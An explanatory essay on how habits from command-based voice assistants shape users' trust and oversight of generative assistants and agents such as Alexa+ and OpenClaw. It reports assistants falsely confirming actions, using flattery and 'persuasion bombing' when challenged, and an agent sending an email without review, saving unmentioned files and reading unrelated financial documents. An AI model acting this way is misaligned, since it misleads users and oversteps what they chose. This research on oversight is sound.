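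The study had only 20 participants, 17 of them women and all from one London university, so it can't show how common these beliefs are. Students may also trust citations more than other people do, because they often read work whose citations are usually reliable. Voice assistants are starting to provide links too. In November 2026, Google began adding a "Sources" button to answers on some smart displays. The button will help people who tap it, though others may simply be reassured by seeing it there.

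### From one answer to the next

Users also have to guess how an assistant will handle requests they haven't tried. With a command-based assistant, they could learn little from one successful command about whether others would work. A generative assistant seems to invite broader conclusions, because someone who has seen it turn on a fan in response to a vague remark about a damp bathroom will naturally assume that it can turn on a lamp.

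In the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, participants estimated a model's chance of answering a question correctly before and after seeing its answer to a different question. The researchers did not name the model.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They saw no reason, for example, to think a model could do arithmetic because it had answered a question about a sitcom correctly. To collect more useful examples, the researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change people's minds, then showed participants more of those. The best predictor scored 0.81 on new examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

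People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (a 46 per cent chance, according to the trained predictor) than after seeing a right one (32 per cent). If the same is true at home, an assistant loses more of its owner's confidence by failing to turn on a lamp than it gains by succeeding, and several days without a failure may not restore that confidence.

People's judgements about what a model could do were often sensible but wrong. When one model correctly worked out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do a short piece of arithmetic, but it could not. The same model kept track of which position each football player held after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical puzzle with different starting positions. A person who had solved the first puzzle would almost certainly solve the second.

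To find out what these misjudgements cost, Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's confidence matched their answers. For a single question, the score is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $b$ is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it is right. A right answer earns more when confidence is high, and a wrong one earns more when confidence is low. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers matter. At $\alpha = 1$ they count the same as right ones, which suits someone who will use the model whenever they think it is more likely than not to be right. At $\alpha = 99$ the score suits someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure. The researchers then averaged the scores and scaled them to run from 0 to 1.

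GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the lower threshold, with 0.569, and lowest at the higher one, with 0.379. But the gap at the higher threshold was small, as the best model scored only 0.392. Each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could account for some of that gap. The confidence figures were also the trained predictor's estimates, not direct answers from people.

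The closeness of the scores matters more than their order. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, a model's score is roughly the average doubt people would have about its wrong answers. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people would have been about 61 or 62 per cent confident in the wrong answers whichever model gave them. Seeing one answer did little to help people recognise where a model would fail. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but people can still misjudge where the remaining mistakes will fall.

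AI systems may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, an unevenness researchers call a "jagged frontier". For example, a smart speaker might be able to rearrange a calendar but not run a coffee routine. Anthis and colleagues asked whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 577 American adults. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The researchers controlled the errors, dividing participants into six groups that saw one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

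Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. For each task, the computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, people who only want to make the most money should bid what they think the attempt is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed 60 per cent of the time should bid $0.30. The last column of the table converts the average bids into chances of success in this way.

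| Failures seen in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

People who saw more failures bid less, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was modest. The bids aren't a pure measure of belief, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own skill, and some bid low to avoid losing money. Still, the chance of success implied by the bids was only 12 percentage points lower among participants who had seen the tool work half the time than among those who had seen it work nine times in ten.

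The type of task made even less difference. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw them on hard diagrams bid $0.25, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers had expected easy failures to do more damage. Earlier experiments had found that people think less of a system's accuracy after it fails at something easy. In this experiment's questionnaire, participants' opinion of how useful AI was to them did fall slightly more after easy failures.

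One possible reason is that the pattern was easy to see, because the diagrams appeared in order of difficulty and participants got a summary of the results before they bid. People may not mind a tool's strange weaknesses if they can tell what they are. Failures at home don't come in order of difficulty. The main comparison also averages bids across new diagrams of varying difficulty, so it can't show whether people who had seen failures on easy diagrams sensibly bid less for easy diagrams and more for hard ones.

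The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. Among participants who saw five failures on easy diagrams, this group bid about $0.09 less than people who followed AI more closely. It was also the only group that bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis after their main prediction had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. They also compared people by how much they follow AI, not by how long they have owned a speaker. But many owners of old speakers probably take little interest in AI, and the commands they use most are the easy ones. A failed lamp or timer command may therefore put them off trying the harder tasks that a generative assistant would do well.

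## Errors that sound like success

When a lamp stays dark after a command, the user knows at once that the command failed. Users of command-based assistants learned to expect failures to be this obvious. The recordings from the Baltimore homes give some idea of how accurate that expectation was.

Mahmood and colleagues sorted the month's 632 errors by type. In at least 145 of them, Alexa said that it didn't know or was having trouble. In another 175, Alexa did not pick up the request, did not respond to it, or did not react to someone who had called it "Alexis". In most of the others, Alexa said or did something the person hadn't asked for. One man wanted to know about Joe Biden's parents and heard about a family of viruses. He told Alexa it had done "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask". Most failed reminder requests came from people trying to stop a ringing reminder,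 so they could hear that the request had failed.

Participants reacted aloud or tried again after about 80 per cent of the errors that disrupted a conversation. They probably noticed more, since a person can hear the wrong song and let it play. But the researchers had no separate category for answers that fit the question but are false, so their error count probably leaves out most of these.

*Users' perceptions of voice assistants (VAs)* (Bilal and Huang, 2025) reports a survey of 150 American students who had used Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant for just over four years on average. Asked in 2021 and 2022 about their worst experiences, 36 per cent described a request that the assistant carried out wrongly, such as calling a friend named John instead of a brother named Josh. Another 25 per cent said it had misunderstood them, and 20 per cent had received irrelevant information. Yet more than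 two-thirds highly trusted the accuracy of what their assistant told them.

That trust was fairly reasonable. Bilal and Huang cite an audit of Alexa's answers to questions about the news, in which Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos found that when Alexa understood the question, its answer was usually relevant and accurate. Users could get by with believing the assistant whenever it seemed to have understood them. That rule works much less well with an LLM, which can understand a question perfectly and still make up the answer.

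### Failures without a signal

The table compares the typical errors of the two kinds of assistant. These overlap somewhat, because the old Alexa sometimes gave false facts and generative assistants still mishear people.

| More typical of | Error | What the user hears | When the user can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-based assistants | No matching action | An apology or a refusal | At once |
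| Command-based assistants | Misheard request | The wrong song, or an answer to another question | Usually at once |
| Generative assistants | Invented fact | A fluent answer to the right question | After checking elsewhere |
| Generative assistants | False report of an action | A normal confirmation | When the result turns out to be missing |
| Generative assistants | Wrong excuse | A believable reason for a failure | When the suggested remedy doesn't help |

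An assistant can falsely report success because the LLM writes the confirmation as well as requesting the action. The harm depends on how soon the user would notice the error. Someone on the sofa can see that the lamp beside it is still on, but someone told that the back door is locked or that a reminder is set for Thursday may learn otherwise only when it is too late. The sleep timers that Gemini for Home sometimes failed to set were a mild example. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often generative assistants report actions they haven't carried out.

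When an assistant gives a wrong excuse, the user knows that something has failed but is misled about why. The owner of the Bosch coffee machine heard a different reason almost every time. The scripted apologies of older assistants explained very little, but they didn't lead people to try to fix the wrong thing.

Users can ask a generative AI assistant "are you sure?", which was rarely possible with command-based ones. The reply is a poor guide to whether the assistant was right, because it may defend a false answer or apologise for a true one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study of professionals at Boston Consulting Group who tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used flattery and other persuasion techniques, which the study called "persuasion bombing". *Behavioral Indicators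 of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) lists the opposite problem, that LLMs may wrongly back down when challenged.

### Fewer errors, more of them missed

An assistant can make fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still leave its user with more undetected ones. The invented figures below describe 1,000 requests to each kind of assistant.

| | Command-based | Generative |
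|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 30 |
| Announced errors | 95 | 6 |
| Silent errors | 5 | 24 |
| Chance that a response with no sign of trouble is wrong | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The last row gives silent errors as a share of all responses that seemed fine, which is 5 out of 905 for the command-based assistant and 24 out of 994 for the generative one. A user who checks only when there is a visible sign of trouble catches 95 errors with the command-based assistant and 6 with the generative one. The generative assistant is right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the command-based one, but it leaves this user with nearly five times as many unnoticed errors.

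Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm the errors do. Say that an announced error does one unit of harm, perhaps the minute it takes to repeat the request, and a silent error does $k$ units. The old assistant's errors then do $95 + 5k$ units of harm and the new one's do $6 + 24k$. These totals are equal when $k = 89/19$, or about 4.7. If $k$ is higher than that, the more accurate assistant is worse for this user. A wrong height for the Statue of Liberty probably does less harm than that, and a missed dose of medicine does far more.

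The new assistant would have to announce 25 of its 30 errors to match the old one's five silent errors. If it still announced only one in five, it would have to cut its errors to about 6 in 1,000.

The new assistant also gives users fewer reminders that it can fail. At 20 requests a day, the old one announces about two failures daily. The new one announces a failure roughly every eight days but makes a silent error about every other day. Someone who judges reliability by the failures they notice would think the new assistant nearly perfect.

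Real command-based assistants may have been worse than this example assumes. In the Baltimore homes, about 125 errors that disrupted a conversation, or 49 per 1,000 requests, drew no visible reaction. Some people surely noticed these errors and said nothing. There is no comparable count for Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, so it's unclear whether their owners miss more or fewer errors than before.

### What the model's wording leaves out

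The calculation assumes that users can't spot a silent error from the answer itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Across their experiments, 301 people in the United States each saw an LLM's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some participants saw GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school to professional level, and others saw a version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions.

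The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true".

To measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, they used

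$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_r N_w}\sum_{i=1}^{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_w} I(C_i > C_j)$$

$N_r$ and $N_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the confidence in right answer $i$, and $C_j$ is the confidence in wrong answer $j$. $I$ is 1 if the right answer got the higher confidence and 0 if it didn't. The result is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, so guessing scores 0.5.

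The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' probabilities therefore contained a useful warning that their explanations didn't convey. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were most confident when the model claimed to be sure, less confident when its answer began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when its answer began "I am not sure". They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them judge the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words, a difference small enough to be chance.

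The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulation used existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that always spoke this way. The matched wording also didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate.

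These questions were far harder for the models than a household's usual requests. The researchers chose them to cover a wide range of confidence, and the models, now several generations old, got only 50 to 63 per cent right.

More recent evidence also suggests that people struggle to recognise an AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in three-quarters of trials. Participants overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice, but also 28 per cent of the right advice. Richer presentations of the advice changed how often people followed it but did not help them tell good advice from bad. With one version of the interface, people accepted 77 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 35 per cent of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 68 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 44 per cent of the wrong advice.

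People may be no more satisfied with a correct answer than with a false one. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska and Spina, 2024) found that satisfaction with a generated answer depended mostly on how diverse its content was, not on whether it was factually correct. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, 16 people tried two assistants for help with PowerPoint and Excel, and often followed wrong instructions word for word. One assistant drew on the software's documentation and gave more accurate help, but the participants didn't notice the difference.

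### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

All of that research used written answers. A spoken answer has no links to inspect and no text to reread, though many people trust written citations without opening them. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on the fact-checking of podcasts and similar audio, describes sound as "continuous and not clickable". To check a claim, listeners have to find the moment they heard it.

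Gaiser and Utz, in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, compared the two forms in two experiments, each with about 400 people in Germany. They invented a service called Yoursearch. Half the participants read its answers as search results, and the others heard the same words in Alexa's voice. Some answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

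In the first experiment, false information lowered the rating by 0.57 points for readers and 0.36 for listeners. In the second, the drops were 0.50 and 0.31. The drop was therefore more than a third smaller for listeners, but even readers marked false answers down only slightly, rating them above 5 out of 7 on average.

In both experiments, listeners also found answers with no source about as credible as answers from a reputable source. Readers found answers without a source less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so this may not be specific to speech.

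*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,222 participants saw the same answers as a Wikipedia-style page, a video of ChatGPT typing, or a video of Alexa speaking. The false versions of the answers contained both factual errors and contradictions. One told people who met a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them.

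In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they heard them than when they read them on a static page. With ChatGPT's typed answers, people in the first experiment did better than with spoken answers and about as well as with the static page. In the second experiment, they did no better than with spoken answers and worse than with the static page. A conversational manner may therefore make people less vigilant even when they can read the words.

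Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than ChatGPT or Alexa, but they found the same information more credible when it came from the text or voice agent.

In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz gives two reasons why people miss errors in speech. A human-like voice makes listeners feel they are dealing with an intelligent being, and we normally assume that people in conversation are telling the truth. Speech is also harder to process, because listeners can't go back over a sentence to spot a contradiction. Anderl and colleagues found some support for the first reason, since participants had a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when either agent gave the answer than when they read the static page. The second reason is less certain. Listeners found the information harder to follow, but greater difficulty tended to go with lower credibility, and listeners reported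 as much mental effort as readers.

Other research shows that speech is persuasive, which isn't quite the same as hiding errors. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an online experiment with 2,165 people in which adding speech to text made an apparent LLM seem more human. According to Stanford's business school, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav found that spoken recommendations for products such as beer and blenders influenced people more than the same recommendations in writing.

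Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have added little on error detection. Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, ran a pilot in which people worked with generative AI on tasks with set rules. Those who used voice produced significantly worse work. Their trust also seemed to match the AI's performance less well, but Shi and Xue describe that result only as "directional", so it may be due to chance. Kang and Rau (2025), in *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, measured 300 people's trust in a voice assistant's answers when they came with different combinations of pictures, text and links. Trust measurements can't show whether people caught mistakes.

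The best comparisons come from studies in which participants listened passively to prepared answers, and some of these studies were done before generative voice assistants were common. Gaiser and Utz expect people to be less critical when they listen at home while doing something else, such as cooking or looking after children. But people at home can also ask follow-up questions, which the participants could not do.

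Real spoken answers also differ from written ones in content. Tom's Guide's *I compared ChatGPT's voice vs text modes side-by-side* found that ChatGPT often gives shorter, simpler answers when people speak to it. If longer spoken answers inspire unearned confidence, as longer written ones do, shorter answers could reduce it. But they could also leave out details and qualifications that might have made a listener suspicious.

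### Does Alexa make people miss errors?

No published study seems to link missed errors to earlier use of command-based assistants. Frequent users of voice assistants appear to find the voices somewhat more trustworthy than other people do, but there is no sign that they are worse at telling accurate statements from inaccurate ones. Twelve of the 16 people who followed wrong software instructions knew assistants such as Siri, but this is very weak evidence because there were so few participants and no comparison by experience. Gaiser and Utz acknowledge that some of their listeners may have recognised Alexa's voice and brought expectations with them, but they didn't test this. Anderl and colleagues asked participants about their usual search behaviour but left the answers out of their analysis.

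In Anderl and colleagues' second experiment, half the participants saw or heard the real brands, and the others got unbranded versions. If people trusted spoken answers because of their history with Alexa, the name might have strengthened the effect, but it made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against carry-over from Alexa, since any talking speaker may remind people of it, and the experiment averaged long-standing owners with people who had never used such a speaker.

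Carry-over from voice assistants also isn't needed to explain why people miss these errors. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues read text, with nothing to remind them of a smart speaker, and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Years of using Alexa might make this problem worse by teaching people that failures are obvious, or reduce it, because many owners learned to check anything important before relying on it.

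Long-time Alexa users may expect an assistant to announce its errors. To test whether this expectation misleads them, researchers could give these users and newcomers of similar age the same generative speaker, with a few announced and silent errors planted among its responses. If it does, both groups should catch the announced errors about equally often, but the long-time users should miss more of the silent ones.

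## From carrying out a command to choosing the steps

Even an assistant that makes no errors can do something its user never chose. Users of command-based assistants expected the assistant to carry out only the actions they named and to treat each request separately from earlier ones. Both expectations are riskier with an agent, which chooses its own steps and may draw on months of stored conversation when choosing them.

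### Booking a table for Friday

Suppose someone tells Alexa+ to "book us a table for Friday". The request gives an action, a day and, vaguely, a group of people, but making the reservation involves several more choices.

| Choice | What the user said | How Alexa+ may settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Nothing | Asks about food and location, makes suggestions, or uses a stored favourite |
| Time | "Friday" | Asks, or infers it from the conversation |
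| Number of people | "Us" | Asks, or uses what it has stored about the household |
| Account | Nothing | Uses the booking account that someone linked earlier |
| Data shared | Nothing | Sends a name and contact details to the booking service and restaurant |
| Payment | Nothing | Often none, but a card on the account may cover a deposit or a missed booking |

The entries for the number of people, data and payment are inferences from how online booking usually works. The rest follow Amazon's descriptions of its product. *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+* says the assistant may ask about the type of food, time and location, and suggests other restaurants if the first choice is full. For appointments such as a manicure, *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+* says Alexa infers the service and schedule from the request and completes the booking only after the customer confirms the details.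 For event tickets, Alexa also adds the booking to the customer's Alexa calendar, according to *About Ticketing with Alexa+*.

Shopifreaks' *Alexa+ adds integrations for Expedia, Yelp, Angi, and Square* points out that the old Alexa could trigger restaurant reservations and Uber rides through add-on skills as far back as 2015. But a command-based system needs a value for every field in a request, and the user normally has to supply each one. A generative assistant can fill in some of them itself. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) describes the Japanese launch of Alexa+ in October 2026, where a presenter asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant. She gave the date and time but not the restaurant's name, and Alexa+ supplied it.

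If Alexa+ reads out the restaurant and time before booking, the user can still say no, but doesn't hear which restaurants it left out. OpenTable has more than 60,000 restaurants, according to a statement on Amazon's developer website, but the sushi restaurant Del Rey wanted was not among them. Someone new to a town could easily assume that three suggestions are the three best places to eat there, when they are only the best three that a particular booking service covers.

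### Purchases that happen later

Alexa+ can also act after the conversation has ended. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* describes Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026. Its Auto-Buy feature buys a product once the price falls to a target, and Scheduled Actions can add items to a cart for the customer to review. Thomas, the Amazon director, had already told Modern Retail in March that he chose an electric guitar for his son with Alexa+ and asked it to buy the guitar if the price fell below a certain amount.

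In these cases the user names the action but may not be charged until weeks later. Alarms on the old Alexa were also instructions for later, but forgetting about a guitar purchase costs more than forgetting about an alarm.

Panay, Amazon's devices chief, described something closer to acting without a request when he said in December 2025 that if a household orders groceries often enough, Alexa "can just order ahead of time for you". *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025) reports the remark while explaining how Amazon will make money from the assistant, so Panay may partly have been describing a plan. He also said that Alexa+ could order deliveries and Uber rides, and that Amazon had more than 150 partners for such services. MediaPost's *Expedia, Yelp, Angi, Square Build Agentic Experiences For Alexa+* says the assistant can also compare hotels and make and manage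 bookings.

Agents on computers can do more. OpenAI's Operator and its rival Manus can work through websites for a user. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, can also write files, run commands and send messages by email or WhatsApp.

Thomas said that customers were completing "three times more purchases on devices" with Alexa+ than with the old version. This is the only published figure here on how often people let the new assistant spend money. As with his usage figures, he gave no baseline, and the figure predates Alexa for Shopping. It suggests that some customers no longer see the speaker as just a timer, but it doesn't show whether they wanted everything they bought. Better evidence would be the share of these orders that customers cancelled or returned, compared with the share on the old Alexa.

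### An email and an unexpected file

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, looked for what they call "delegation regret", where an agent does a task well but the user wishes it had asked first. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use the agent OpenClaw for five tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning two days of work and emailing a professor. The files were invented, and the agent used a test email account.

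All 20 students complained that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. Their average trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10, although many thought the message itself was fine.

The task was to draft *and send* an email, so this is not strong evidence that agents go beyond what users ask for. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. The students wanted a chance to check the message, much as Siri's early users insisted on reading theirs before sending them.

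The planning task is a better example. OpenClaw gave the students a schedule and also saved it as a file in their folder, which surprised eight of them. One noted that OpenClaw hadn't mentioned the file. Several students were also uneasy that OpenClaw had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the payment deadline. Nobody had requested these small steps, and an owner of the old Alexa would have had little reason to look for them.

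Before they started, 15 of the 20 students listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, so most of them did not expect an agent to do only what they told it to do. People who know AI mainly through smart speakers may be less wary, but the study didn't include any.

Some unwanted actions come from a wrong guess rather than an extra step. When Thalberg asked for the lamp and the assistant adjusted the heating instead, it still took one action for one request, and he noticed quickly. A second booking, or a message to the wrong restaurant, might go unnoticed until Friday.

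### What the assistant remembers

A successful follow-up question only partly corrects users' belief that each request stands alone. They can't learn from it that a remark might affect an answer three months later or on a different device.

Amazon advertises that Alexa+ keeps the context of conversations across Echo speakers, phones and web browsers. A parent can discuss a science project with the speaker and then ask the shopping app for supplies without explaining the project again. Panay used Alexa+ to recall which restaurants his youngest daughter had suggested. Thomas gets low-carbohydrate recipes because Alexa+ has stored his diet, and it can flag ingredients he may still have from his last order.

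Thomas described Alexa as "built for the whole household, not just one person". The woman in Senette's study worried that relatives would change how the assistant behaves, and with Alexa+ that worry makes sense. If a teenager keeps asking for sushi places, a parent's request for "somewhere nice" might bring up sushi.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed chat histories that 80 regular ChatGPT users had obtained under European data protection law and donated for research. The histories contained 2,050 stored memories, 96 per cent of which ChatGPT had created without the user asking it to remember, save or forget something. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that were worded differently. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that about 95 per cent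 of 7,051 memory updates were made automatically.

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete them. But users may not expect the kind of detail it saves. According to Dash and colleagues, 52 per cent of the memories they studied contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. Just over a third of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive details unless the user asks. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators 74 per cent of the time on personal data.

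Most of the memories (84 per cent) followed directly from what the user had told ChatGPT. The others are harder for a user to anticipate. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares AI companions and assistants, finds that some systems record only what the user said, while others also record what the system concluded about the user. One system, GAIA, excludes the assistant's own claims so that its guesses aren't stored as facts about the person. A user who gets an answer that seems to fit them can't tell whether it is based on their own words, an inference or something the assistant said earlier.

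### Who else takes part

When someone books a table through an assistant, information may pass through several companies. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States to start booking a New York hotel with Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and with ChatGPT, which used Expedia. Participants entered made-up personal details, stopped just before submitting the request, and drew where they thought the information went.

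The drawings for Gemini fell into four groups. Four people thought Gemini did most of the work itself and passed information to Google. Four thought they dealt with Google through Gemini. Another four thought Gemini and Google were the same thing. The remaining nine drew Gemini sending their details straight to the hotel service, without Google as a separate party.

For ChatGPT, all 21 drew information going from themselves to ChatGPT and then to Expedia. They left out OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT and receives what people type into it. Wang and colleagues judge all four pictures incomplete or inaccurate.

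Twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the visible Expedia logo helped because it let people include a familiar company in their picture of how the system worked, whereas they saw Google Hotels as part of Google. A simpler explanation may be that people worried more about Gemini because it asked for their card details. Gemini appeared to complete the booking inside the chat, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish it, and six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because it had not asked for sensitive information.

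Wang and colleagues did not compare people by their use of voice assistants, so the drawings can't show whether people carried over mental models from those assistants. An Alexa owner would probably remember Amazon, because its name is on the box, but might be more likely to forget OpenTable, having linked the account once, perhaps a year ago, and spoken only to Alexa since.

People who use agents at work don't necessarily understand them better. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarises a study by Brachman and colleagues of 24 employees of a large technology company who used an agentic chatbot to look up information. Seventeen explained it in terms of search, and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. Participants often judged answers by features such as length, and were highly confident in some wrong answers. Sixteen wanted to know more about how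 the chatbot reached its answers, but five of them never opened the details it provided.

### Treating an agent as a remote control

Someone who treats an agent as a remote control expects one action for each instruction. They might spell out every step when the agent could have worked out the steps itself, or wrongly assume that it will do nothing beyond the steps they gave.

There is good evidence that people spell out steps for AI systems. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for the same long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The professionals gave the colleague a goal and room for judgement, but gave the AI system detailed steps, background material and rules for when to stop and report back.

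The participants wrote strict instructions partly because they thought AI followed instructions too literally. But they also feared that it would carry on regardless, or "just steamroll right ahead", as one put it. They expected the agent to act on its own and doubted its judgement, which is almost the opposite of believing that it does only what you name. Petridis and colleagues also suggest that people learned to give direct commands by using LLMs, which would explain the habit without years of using Siri. The participants were early adopters, and they wrote the instructions but didn't run them.

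Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) report a closer match in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*. They watched 31 people use Operator or Manus for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. None had used an agent before, though most used generative AI daily. Some thought they had to divide the task up and give the agent one step at a time, so they asked for only the first. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and they felt stuck. This fits Allan's old complaint about Siri and sub-tasks, but Shome and colleagues don't report how many people did this or whether they had used voice assistants for longer than the other participants.

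There is much less evidence for the second problem, assuming that nothing else will happen. The best example is the eight students who were surprised by a file, but most of their group had worried about unintended actions beforehand. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of incidents that users of coding agents described in public, helps explain how such an assumption could persist. It notes that the limit a person relies on may be a written rule, a technical barrier or just a habit they have learned from watching the system. Ten years of watching Alexa do one small thing at a time could produce a strong habit of this kind, but the new software does not enforce it.

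### Treating it as a person

The opposite mistake is to think of the agent as someone who understands what you want, takes your side and checks with you when in doubt. Amazon's language encourages this. Panay calls Alexa "she" and has described the assistant as a butler and a personal shopper.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) separates a system's ability to act by itself from its ability to feel, two ideas that stories about AI often combine. Alexa+ could choose every step of a booking without feeling anything. It could also do the job well without being loyal to the customer, in the sense of putting their interests ahead of Amazon's. Amazon now sells "Agentic Ads", which can show a music fan an upcoming concert on an Echo Show and let them buy tickets in the same conversation. Papa Johns uses them to take pizza orders. This doesn't prove that Alexa+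 favours advertisers when someone asks for a restaurant, but most people would want to know if an assistant acting for them had an arrangement with a pizza chain.

The evidence that users make this mistake is mixed. Seymour and colleagues watched students use Copilot, and some wrote prompts as if they were asking a person because they believed it responded like one. That belief concerns how to word a prompt, and wording prompts this way often works. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) describe a relationship that goes beyond wording. They collected diaries and chat transcripts from 24 people who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week, and interviewed all of them. Familiarity from personalised replies helped participants trust the AI, and its warm, personal language also seemed to discourage them from remembering that it was a machine.

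However, these participants' trust was also based on fairly nuanced ideas about generative AI and on knowing that they controlled the conversation. They had chosen to use AI for emotional support, so we can't infer much from them about people who want to book a restaurant table.

The same person can move between the two views. In *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), software developers tended to treat an AI agent as a partner when they thought it knew more than they did, and as a tool when they thought they knew more. Someone might therefore dictate every detail when booking a table in their own neighbourhood, but let the same assistant choose everything on a trip to Rome.

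Earlier use of command-based assistants predicts treating a generative assistant like a remote control more clearly than it predicts treating it like a person. People compared the old Alexa to a friend or a silly child, but it kept no memory of a request after answering it, so they had little reason to think it was looking after them. An assistant that remembers a daughter's favourite sushi restaurant gives them more reason to think so. If Volpato and colleagues are right that personalisation builds trust, long-time owners may begin by giving Alexa+ single commands and come to treat it more like a person as it stores more about them.

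In Shome and colleagues' study, some participants made this change within an hour. They stopped thinking of the agent as a tool that needed careful instructions, and one described it "as if it were an administrative assistant". This was an improvement, since they had been doing work that the agent could do for them. But another participant, planning a holiday, complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool or the plaza, which a human assistant would probably have done.

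## What ordinary users can oversee

Someone who lets an assistant choose a hotel room can still catch a bad choice. They have to notice the problem, question it and intervene. A weakness at any of these steps can make the others ineffective. For example, a user who doubts a booking but doesn't know how to cancel it will still pay for the room.

Each of the five expectations that people learned from command-based assistants would weaken at least one step.

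| Step | Expectation that weakens it | What the user might do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | When it fails, you can tell | Treat a cheerful confirmation as proof of a booking |
| Noticing | It does only what was named | Never look for a new calendar entry |
| Questioning | It does a short list of things | Never ask which restaurants it left out |
| Questioning | The right words give the same result | Reword the request instead of doubting the answer |
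| Intervening | It does only what was named | Cancel the table but leave the calendar entry |
| Intervening | Each request stands alone | Correct today's answer but not the stored memory behind it |

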